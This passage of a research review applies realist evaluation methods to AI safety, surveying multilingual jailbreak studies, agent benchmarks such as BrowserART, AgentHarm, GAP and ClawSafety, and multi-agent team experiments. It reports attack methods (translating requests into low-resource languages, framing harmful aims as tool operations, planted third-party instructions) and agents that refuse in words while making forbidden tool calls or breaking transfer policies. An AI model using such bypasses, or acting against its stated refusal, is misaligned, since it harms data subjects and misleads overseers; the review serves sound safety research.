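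Neither account is complete in realist terms, because a context-mechanism-outcome configuration has to include both the context and the process that fails in it. Wei and colleagues identify processes but do not say in which deployment contexts each one matters most, while the distinction between scaffolds and situations sorts the contexts without identifying the process that fails in each. For example, a complete configuration might be that when a scaffold lets a model act through tool calls (context), a disposition it learned as a way of writing replies does not affect its choice of call (mechanism), so it makes calls that it would have refused to describe in chat (outcome). The scheme makes a modest contribution by requiring researchers to fill in all three parts and then test how they fit together.

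### The dispute over realist trials

Some realists doubt that experiments can provide such a test. Their objection comes from a long argument about randomized trials, in which researchers assign people or institutions to a programme by chance. *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* (Jamal, Fletcher and colleagues, 2015) sets out a plan for a realist trial of Learning Together, an anti-bullying programme. Of 40 secondary schools in England, 20 received the programme and 20 did not. The programme included lessons in social and emotional skills, groups in which staff and students reviewed school rules, and training for staff in restorative practice, which brings bullies and victims together to discuss the harm and repair it.

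The plan had three stages:

1. The researchers used sociological theory and a pilot study to write hypotheses. They expected the programme to break down barriers between staff and students, which would make students more committed to school and less likely to bully. They expected larger effects in schools with more disadvantaged students.
2. They would revise the hypotheses after interviews and observations, but before collecting the final survey data.
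3. They would test the revised hypotheses statistically, using mediators to study mechanisms and moderators to study context.

Van Belle and colleagues replied that this was not realist research. In their view, all but one of the mechanisms that Jamal's team listed in a table were activities, the exception being the increased commitment of disengaged students. They also objected that the plan tested mechanisms and contexts in separate hypotheses, although a realist explanation depends on the relationship between them. They accepted measurements as partial indicators of a mechanism, but thought the control a trial requires would limit the trial to a few simple configurations.

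Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, defended the plan. They agreed that nobody can observe mechanisms directly but argued that data can still test hypotheses about them indirectly. They called randomization "philosophically trivial", a practical way to make two groups comparable. Pawson and Tilley had themselves praised a comparison of prisoners' actual and predicted reoffending, and Bonell and colleagues saw no reason why assigning people to groups by chance should make a comparison less realist.

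Their reply also gives three possible explanations for a trial that finds no effect: the mechanism may not exist, the context may have left it inactive, or another mechanism may have counteracted it. The last two correspond closely to mismatched generalization and competing objectives, respectively. They also make a theory harder to refute, since its defenders can always appeal to one of them. To prevent this, researchers need separate evidence that the mechanism was inactive or that something opposed it.

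Porter, McConnell and Reid (2017), in *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials*, took a position between the two sides. They agreed with Van Belle and colleagues that trials do not fit Pawson and Tilley's version of realism, which combines resources and reasoning in a single mechanism. They preferred critical realism, a related philosophy that treats social structures and human choices as separate causes. On this view, an experiment creates artificial conditions in which one mechanism can take effect without interference. For example, gravity and buoyancy together determine whether an object floats, but scientists can study each separately. A trial approximates this isolation by using random assignment to balance other factors, but it cannot show what happens when many mechanisms operate together in ordinary life. Porter and colleagues would therefore combine trials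 with research on context and on participants' experiences.

The finished trial supports the defenders on the main point. *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?* (Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell, 2022) reports that after three years students in the Learning Together schools experienced less bullying, although aggressive behaviour did not differ between the groups. A first analysis of all the schools together found no sign that the proposed mechanisms were responsible. After studying the interviews, the researchers predicted that a sense of belonging would matter only in schools with strong leadership, little bullying at the start and an inclusive culture. In those schools, increased belonging helped explain the fall in bullying. Bullying also fell in the other schools, but belonging did not explain it there, which is why averaging over all the schools had hidden the pattern.

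The trial also showed that some hypotheses were wrong. Disadvantaged students did not benefit more than others, and some of the mechanisms that participants expected to matter most had only an average effect or none. Warren and colleagues conceded one of their critics' points, that a programme introduces resources rather than mechanisms into a context.

The evidence about belonging still has a weakness, because the trial randomly assigned schools to the programme but could not randomly assign how much belonging each student felt. Something else, such as better teaching, could have both increased belonging and reduced bullying. Many of the analyses were also exploratory and not in the trial's original plan. Other trials may provide firmer evidence, but few exist. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, a recent review, found only one example in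 practice, although *School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal* describes another that is under way.

### What changes when the participant is a model

Researchers who study models can avoid some of these difficulties. If Y(c) is the outcome in context c, the effect of changing the context from a to b is Y(b) − Y(a). Evaluators can observe only one of these terms for a school, because it either receives a programme or does not. Researchers can observe both for a model by giving it a request in chat, then starting afresh and giving it the same request with tools. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this property to produce artificial data in which both outcomes are known, to test statistical methods that normally have to estimate the unobserved outcome.

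Models usually generate text partly at random, so researchers need to repeat each request several times. Repetition also shows whether a change in the average refusal rate comes from all requests or only some. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in chat and 60% with tools. It might refuse every request less reliably with tools. Or it might always refuse 60 of 100 requests in both contexts, never refuse 10 in either, and always refuse the other 30 in chat but never with tools. In the second case, researchers should look for what those 30 requests have in common.

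*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) removes the effect of chance in another way. It treats a model as a set of equations whose output depends on the input and on random numbers. Researchers can then keep the random numbers the same, change something inside the model and see how a particular sentence would have come out.

The ability to change a model's internal activity is even more useful, because it addresses the weakness in the evidence about belonging. Researchers could test a proposed mechanism for refusal as follows:

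1. Measure the relevant internal activity where the model refuses and where it fails to.
2. Weaken that activity where the model normally refuses. Refusals should become rarer.
3. Strengthen it where the model normally fails. Refusals of harmful requests should recover, without a similar rise in refusals of harmless ones.

Researchers can change a model's internal activity more directly than anyone could raise or lower students' sense of belonging while leaving the rest of the school unchanged. But the intervention may also affect other processes in the model, and the label that researchers give to a pattern of activity is itself a hypothesis. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think model internals are not yet understood well enough to evaluate safety rigorously. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect the internal activity of commercial models.

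Rerunning a model does not by itself isolate the cause of a difference. Adding a tool may change the wording and length of the input and the form of the output at the same time, so researchers have to vary these separately. The limitation that Porter and colleagues describe also remains. An agent that has worked for hours, with a memory of earlier steps and messages from strangers, is in a less controlled setting than any test, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

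These advantages are also much greater for the deployment mapping than for the training mapping. Anyone with access to a model can change the language of a request, but changing how much Swahili the model saw in pretraining requires training a new model. Researchers can therefore test claims about what activates a disposition far more easily than claims about how pretraining shaped it.

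## Comparing the same models across languages

The simplest test of whether alignment training carries over to other languages is to translate a set of harmful requests and give every version to the same model. Because the model's parameters stay the same, any difference in its answers comes from the input or from chance. In realist terms, researchers vary the context and record the outcome but do not observe the mechanism, so they cannot tell whether a model missed the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway.

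Early studies with this design suggested that alignment training fails in low-resource languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into such languages and bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time, a figure Fukui (2026) cites in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful output about three times as often when prompted in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. In 2024, Shen and colleagues reported that alignment training often improved behaviour more in high-resource languages than in others.

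Recent differences between well-resourced languages are small and vary in direction. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) gave 14 models harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and scored each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1, but only because a filter blocked every request before it reached the model, so their scores don't measure the effect of alignment training. The other 12 models scored on average about 0.03 lower over all four languages than in English alone. Because the four-language score includes English, the average drop in the other three languages must be about 0.04. When the other languages were included, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher.

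### Separating the model, the language and the request

A failure rate cannot show whether a model is generally weak, whether it struggles with a language or whether a request was translated oddly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They used Deng and colleagues' MultiJail dataset, which contains 315 English requests, each translated into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 combinations of model and randomness level. They ran each combination ten times on every request in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

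The researchers analysed the grades with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here each model setting is a student and each request is a question:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, as in the reward model's formula for preferences. The first two terms in the brackets describe the model setting, and the other three describe the difficulty of the request. Because English is the reference language, its δ, γ and τ are zero. The values below are invented.

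| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How sharply the request separates safer settings from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |
| θ | How safe the setting is in general | 1 | 1 |
| δ | How much safer the setting is in this language than in English | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | 0 | 0 |
| γ | Difficulty that the language adds to every request | 0 | 0.1 |
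| τ | Difficulty particular to this request in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| P(safe) | Probability of a safe answer | 88% | 60% |

The calculation gives σ(2 × 1), or 88%, in English and σ(2 × (0.8 − 0.6)), or 60%, in Swahili. If τ were zero, the Swahili figure would be 80%, so most of the drop comes from this particular request, and retraining the model on Swahili in general might do little to reduce it. A different model with a δ of +0.3 and a τ of zero would reach 92% in Swahili, making it safer there than in English.

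The terms show where a failure occurs but not why. Since τ is whatever the other terms leave over, it could reflect a bad translation, an unfamiliar concept or a gap in the safety training. Separating τ from γ also requires an assumption, because adding a constant to γ and subtracting it from every τ leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulated data, this method worked well when some requests became harder in translation and others easier, but it did worse than choosing requests at random when half became harder and none easier.

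The fitted values of τ were highest for requests about physical crimes such as theft, and lower for more abstract subjects such as discrimination. Large values were most common in Javanese and Swahili. Otherwise, in settings where models refused requests involving one kind of harm, they generally refused the others too.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one language at a time, fitted the terms to the rest and predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The formula averaged 0.875, compared with 0.701 for predictions based on each setting's overall failure rate and 0.5 for guessing.

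This result gives only limited support to the account of language, because nobody can estimate τ for a language without data, and the result was the same 0.875 with τ removed. The accuracy comes from knowing which settings are safer and which requests are harder, so it mostly shows that these differences carry over between languages. When the researchers left out all of one company's models, the formula did slightly worse (0.834) than looking up how often other models had answered the same request safely in the same language (0.863).

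### Models that fail most in English

Twenty-two of the 61 settings failed more often in English than in any other language. They were all 16 settings of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Settings of the same model behave alike, so these are not 22 independent cases. Counting by model gives a similar proportion, with six of the 16 models failing most in English. OpenAI's models fit the older pattern better, and their failure rates were often highest in Swahili or Javanese.

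The gap was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight Grok settings without step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's model failed about 3% of the time across all languages, so the ranking of languages for that model rests on much smaller differences.

The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, a dataset translated by a different method, and 22 of 53 settings again did worst in English. Eight of Grok's settings were no longer among them, and eight of OpenAI's were new. The reversal therefore does not depend on one dataset, but the models that show it apparently vary by dataset.

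These results show that "low-resource language" does not adequately describe the context in which alignment training fails. Pawson and Tilley warned evaluators against treating a place as a context, and a language is a similar kind of label. A useful account would also have to include something about the model, but we cannot tell what from failure rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but they have no evidence about the mechanism. Most settings still did worst in some language other than English, so the reversal does not show that low-resource languages are safe.

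Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it did not understand the requests. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look through Grok's answers in four languages for signs that it had not understood the request. It found such signs in about 4% of answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. Removing those answers raised the Javanese failure rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six percentage points below the English rate.

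The audit makes it unlikely that Grok largely failed to understand the requests, but the researchers did not run it on the DeepSeek and Anthropic settings that also did worst in English. They also counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that refused after recognizing one alarming word would have passed. Testing harmless requests in each language would have helped to show whether models were doing this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes such requests and attributes the near-zero failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to broad refusal in every language tested.

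### Understanding and refusal in West African languages

When models know a language poorly, their failure to understand requests can produce a false reversal. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for a Nigerian setting and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers then judged about 120 sampled answers per model and language, scoring separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

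| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 68% | 28% |

Four of the six models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but of those four, only Gemini 2.0 Flash understood most of the requests. Qwen3 32B almost never understood the Yoruba requests or gave harmful answers to them. Nigerian Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and five of the six models understood it better than Yoruba. Four of the six gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English. This supports the view that poor comprehension hid alignment failures in Yoruba.

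The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, and the judges may not have been able to tell from a curt refusal whether it had understood. For Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, the judges marked more answers as harmful than as showing comprehension, so they counted some answers as harmful that showed no understanding of the request. That model sometimes just repeated the prompt.

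Faruna (2026) reports a steeper decline in *LSR*, a benchmark for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text exists in each language, which we would expect if safety training carried over better to languages the model knows well.

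However, the comparison varies both language and framing. The English requests were blunt, whereas Faruna wrote new ones in the other languages and gave them a culturally familiar framing. Faruna states that the model also refused framed requests in English at high rates but does not give the figures. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases, so it could record a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single response changes its refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

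The benchmark's published summary measure doesn't match its definition. Faruna defines it as the proportion of English refusals that disappear in another language, which for Igala would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published value of 0.55 is the difference between the two refusal rates, 0.90 − 0.35. Using translated requests and human judges, Anyanwu and colleagues found a smaller drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 69% refusal in English to 55% in Yoruba. They tested an older model with different requests, but the contrast gives some reason to suspect that Faruna's method enlarged the gap.

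### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui tested whether a system prompt intended as a safety measure can do harm in some languages. The study therefore bears on how a trained model responds to instructions and only indirectly on alignment training. In each simulation, a model played ten characters in a residential facility where pressure to take part in coercive acts grew over 15 turns. Fukui instructed some, all or none of the characters to refuse to take part and to protect the vulnerable. Each group was scored on an index of "collective pathology". To calculate it, Fukui put the shares of utterances with private thoughts, sexual content and protective language on a common scale, then added the first two and subtracted the third.

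With Llama 3.3 70B and 15 simulations per condition, giving all ten characters the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the index fell in eight and rose in eight. The largest rises were in Dutch, Italian and French, so neither a shortage of training text nor a simple contrast between Western and Asian cultures explains the split.

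The evidence for a backfire is mostly weak. Across all 1,174 simulations in the larger experiment, the average effect in the eight "backfiring" languages was not distinguishable from zero. The instruction failed to help in those languages, but the results don't show that it did harm. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts, which the software recognized by brackets and asterisks. Sexual content and protective language did not differ significantly. A character who puts more thoughts in brackets is not clearly behaving worse, and the use of brackets may vary between languages for stylistic reasons.

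Fukui proposes that the Japanese result arose because the characters appealed to group harmony when they should have defended individuals. About 89% of protective language in Japanese took this form, compared with 41% in English. But appeals to harmony count as protective language, which lowers the index, so they cannot directly explain why it rose.

The instruction was in English whatever language the characters spoke, so its effect may have depended on how well the model followed English instructions while writing in another language. A model translated the other materials, and no native speakers checked them. When Fukui tried GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, neither showed the Japanese rise. The index fell in English for both, although Qwen's fall could have been due to chance. The instruction also failed Fukui's check with these two models because it did not reliably increase protective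 language. The first experiment, which produced the Japanese reversal, was exploratory and not preregistered. The study is a reason to test safety instructions in the languages where companies use them, but it does not establish that the instructions backfire in any language.

### Translation, judges, culture and training data

Translation errors seem to matter little on average but a great deal in particular cases. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between translation quality and τ, which means quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ. Yet native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. One Bengali version of a request about hot-wiring a car asked how to warm it up. Its τ was among the highest in the dataset, although a model that answers this question has not obviously failed at anything.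 No native speakers rated the translations into Javanese and Swahili, where large values of τ were most common.

Grading is another source of error, because most large studies use a language model as the judge, and the judge may struggle with the same languages as the model being tested. *BabelJudge* (2026) notes that such judges become much less reliable in lower-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that they often overestimate performance in these languages.

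In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three model judges agreed less in Bengali (0.68) and Javanese (0.66) than in English (0.78), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human evaluators agreed perfectly with GPT-5.2's judgments in Swahili, but they checked only 30 answers and read them in machine translation. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised one Grok setting's failure rate from 28.8% to 32.7%. Shifts of this size could not erase Grok's gap between English and Bengali, but they could change how languages rank for a model that rarely fails.

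A faithful translation can still amount to a different request. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. To separate wording from culture, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) paired literal translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with versions that native speakers adapted to local culture. The study measured the models' internal activity, not their answers, and found that the adaptation had no uniform effect.

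Even with better translations and judges, outsiders would not know what was in the training data, including which languages companies used in alignment training. Grok's lower failure rate in Bengali could come from safety training in Bengali or from training that made the model especially compliant in English, and outsiders cannot tell which. Knowing that a language was in the data would not be enough either. Aya 101's developers trained it on Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Researchers who do the alignment training themselves can at least control that part of the data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm.

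## Comparing chat, tool use and agents

A model still answers a translated request in prose, but a model with tools can also act. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusals models learn for chat carry over when the models operate a web browser. Their test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. In the chat version of one task, the user asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number. In the browser version, the user names the recipient, and the model can write the email and send it.

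OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of BrowserART's harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar result from Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them when used outside the agent. Neither result shows that the tools themselves caused the difference. In BrowserART, the browser versions of the tasks were more specific than the chat versions, and the agent also had to read web pages.

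*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests longer tasks. It includes 110 malicious tasks, or 440 counting variants, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight imitation tools. The benchmark gives an agent a harm score for the parts of the task it completes and records refusals separately. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. These scores are for agents only, so they don't show how much of the compliance came from using the models as agents rather than in chat.

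All these models date from 2024. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that the best newer models refuse most malicious requests even as agents. But in tests from 2026, many models are still less careful when taking actions than when chatting.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira built their GAP benchmark to catch models that refuse a request in writing but carry it out with a tool. They tested six models, each from a different company, as assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, seven requests were for restricted data and two were legitimate.

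Every request came with one of three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety prompt added that the model should check whether an action was authorized and explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call tools proactively. The researchers also used two wordings of each request and three levels of monitoring. They ran each combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable results.

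They scored text and tool calls separately:

- An exchange is safe in text (T) if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools.
- It is safe in tool calls (C) if the model attempted no forbidden call.
- It counts as a GAP case if it is safe in text but not in tool calls, or T ∧ ¬C.

The combined score adds information that the two averages lack. If a model refuses in 50 of 100 exchanges and makes a forbidden call in 50, the averages are the same whether it did both in the same 50 exchanges or never did both in the same exchange.

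With the safety prompt, all six models produced GAP cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of the requests for restricted data. Of these, 108 came from the legal field. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt. It refused in 266 final replies, but had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those exchanges (79%).

A model makes its tool calls before it writes its final reply, and only that reply counts towards the text score. A model might therefore fetch patient records, realize that it should not share them, and decline. This is still a failure, because the records have left the database, but the model failed by thinking too late rather than by saying one thing while doing another.

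The wording of the system prompt had a much larger effect. The first three columns of figures show how often each model avoided forbidden calls when the request was for restricted data.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Called no tool at all, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 22% |
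| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 14% |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 with only one prompt could have rated it fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on the prompt. DeepSeek did best with the prompt that encouraged tool use, apparently because it used its tools less. It called no tools in 35% of exchanges, up from 7%, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

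They also suspect that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. Among exchanges with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time under the neutral prompt. But this comparison is unfair to a cautious model. If a request can be met only by a forbidden call, the right response is to call nothing, and the comparison leaves out those responses. A better check is whether Claude uses its tools when the request is legitimate. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate exchanges, but this doesn't show that it used its tools, since a model that never called a tool would get the same result.

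### When any call counts as forbidden

How bad these results look depends on what the researchers counted as forbidden. Their simulated tools return all the data they hold, whatever the model asks for, and the tool descriptions label the data as sensitive. In four of the six fields, any call to such a tool therefore counted as a violation. In the other two, pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the scoring program also checked what the model had asked for.

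A program can apply the rule the same way every time, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. The rule also fits the idea that a query causes harm as soon as it runs. However, a company installs an assistant like this to call such tools, and the company's own software would normally check what the user is allowed to see. A model might reasonably rely on that check. In one exchange, Claude recognized that a request was manipulative but still tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt in that run, but other runs had no access controls.

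Cartagena and Teixeira used the legitimate requests to estimate how often the rule flags innocent behaviour. It flagged 147 of 3,887 exchanges, or 3.8%. DeepSeek accounted for 92 of them, and its rate of 14.2% makes its other results harder to interpret. In one case, it had already found the setting it needed but then requested the entire list of settings. For the other five models, the rate was at most 4.5%, far too low to explain their failures. The check covers only legitimate requests, so it does not show whether a single exploratory call in response to a suspicious request should count as a violation.

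Naming a tool may prompt a model to use it, which raises a doubt about Gupta and colleagues' results. Cartagena and Teixeira's test helps with this doubt because it used two wordings, one that named the tool and one that stated only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 points, so naming the tools probably explains little of the failure in their test.

Under the neutral prompt, blocking forbidden calls reduced the share of exchanges in which personal data reached the user by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

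### What changes when a model gets tools

BrowserART and GAP show that models fail when they have tools, but not which part of the change from chat to tool use matters. Three studies each vary one part: the wording of the request, the actions available, or the software around the model.

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* varies the wording. It uses 1,040 pairs of prompts in which one prompt states a harmful request directly and the other expresses the same aim as a series of tool operations. Refusals fell in all three models tested:

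| Model | Refused when stated directly | Refused as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

Because the prompts come in pairs, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which a model refused one version but not the other. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of pairs in which the model refused only the direct version and c is the number in which it refused only the tool version. If the wording made no difference, the statistic would exceed about 3.84 less than 5% of the time. All three drops were significant by a wide margin.

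The effect depended on the kind of harm. Models complied with more than half of the tool versions for some practical harms, such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. One explanation is that fraud can be broken into steps that each look like office work, while hateful text is hateful however it is requested. If so, part of the drop comes from models failing to detect the harm rather than from a special weakness in how they choose actions. This is possible even though a model rated at least 98.9% of the pairs as having the same meaning, because two prompts can mean the same thing without being equally easy to recognize as harmful.

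In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts the same and varied whether the model could act. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to transfer money under a policy that capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum, but never asked them to break the policy. They tested each model with no tools, with a transfer tool that allowed violations, and with one that blocked them.

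Without tools, Llama never gave advice that violated the policy. With tools, it broke or tried to break the policy in 63% of the plain requests and 85% of the ambiguously worded ones. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. Llama's rate fell to 12% when the request described an emergency, so pressure alone does not explain its behaviour.

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations. The design supports this more directly than BrowserART does, but it compares two different outcomes. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the researchers measured what it said instead. Without tools, Mistral still gave advice that violated the policy in 18% of the requests involving arithmetic, which contradicts the abstract's claim of perfect compliance. The study also covers only one task and two fairly old models.

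Another of its findings is hard to interpret. For requests involving arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in 41% when the software allowed them. Yu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that safeguards hide bad behaviour, but blocking cannot explain the lower figure, which comes from the runs without a safeguard.

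The software around the model may matter as well. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary office work in which some of the material contained harmful instructions from a third party. Across 120 cases, the failure rate of five models ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1. When Sonnet 4.6 was run on three agent frameworks, it failed in 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6% of cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had warned that good behaviour might not carry over to new scaffolds in this way. With so few cases, however, the 8.6-point spread between frameworks could easily be due to chance, and it is less convincing than the 35-point spread between models.

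### Safe agents and incapable ones

A model can also score low on harm because it is incompetent, so Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each malicious task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmless versions it did not refuse. Its low harm score therefore reflects refusal rather than incompetence.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, examined the problem more closely in agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. For example, a user wants to download a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. A safe agent asks the user before paying, and an unsafe one taps the button to subscribe. An agent that taps an empty part of the screen avoids spending money without showing any judgement. The table gives results for five of the eight agents tested, based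 on the 684 moments that a program could score.

| Agent | General phone-use score | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases. It still looks almost as good as Claude Opus 4.6 if we count only unsafe actions, because AutoGLM avoided harm in 90.5% of cases and Claude in 92.1%.

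However, ability does not determine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 have nearly the same general score, yet MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often. Alignment training is an obvious possible explanation, although the study did not test it.

The "neither" column probably includes some good decisions. Tang and colleagues put an action there if it matched neither the safe nor the unsafe action they had defined, so an agent that deliberately left the subscription page could be counted with one that tapped at random. The column grew when they removed the screen image, and it tended to be larger for weaker agents. We would expect both results if most of these cases were failures of ability, but the results don't show that all of them were.

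Models behave less safely with tools than in chat, and incompetence cannot explain the difference. An agent that fails at a harmful task causes less harm, so its failure makes it look safer than it is. If anything, the earlier studies underestimate the drop in safety for models that use tools badly.

### Shared responsibility in teams

Developers increasingly have several agents work on one job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that such a group can behave badly even when each member has had alignment training. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens.

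In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating only 27 would cost an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

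One experiment compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. A developer could not have predicted either result from tests of the single agent.

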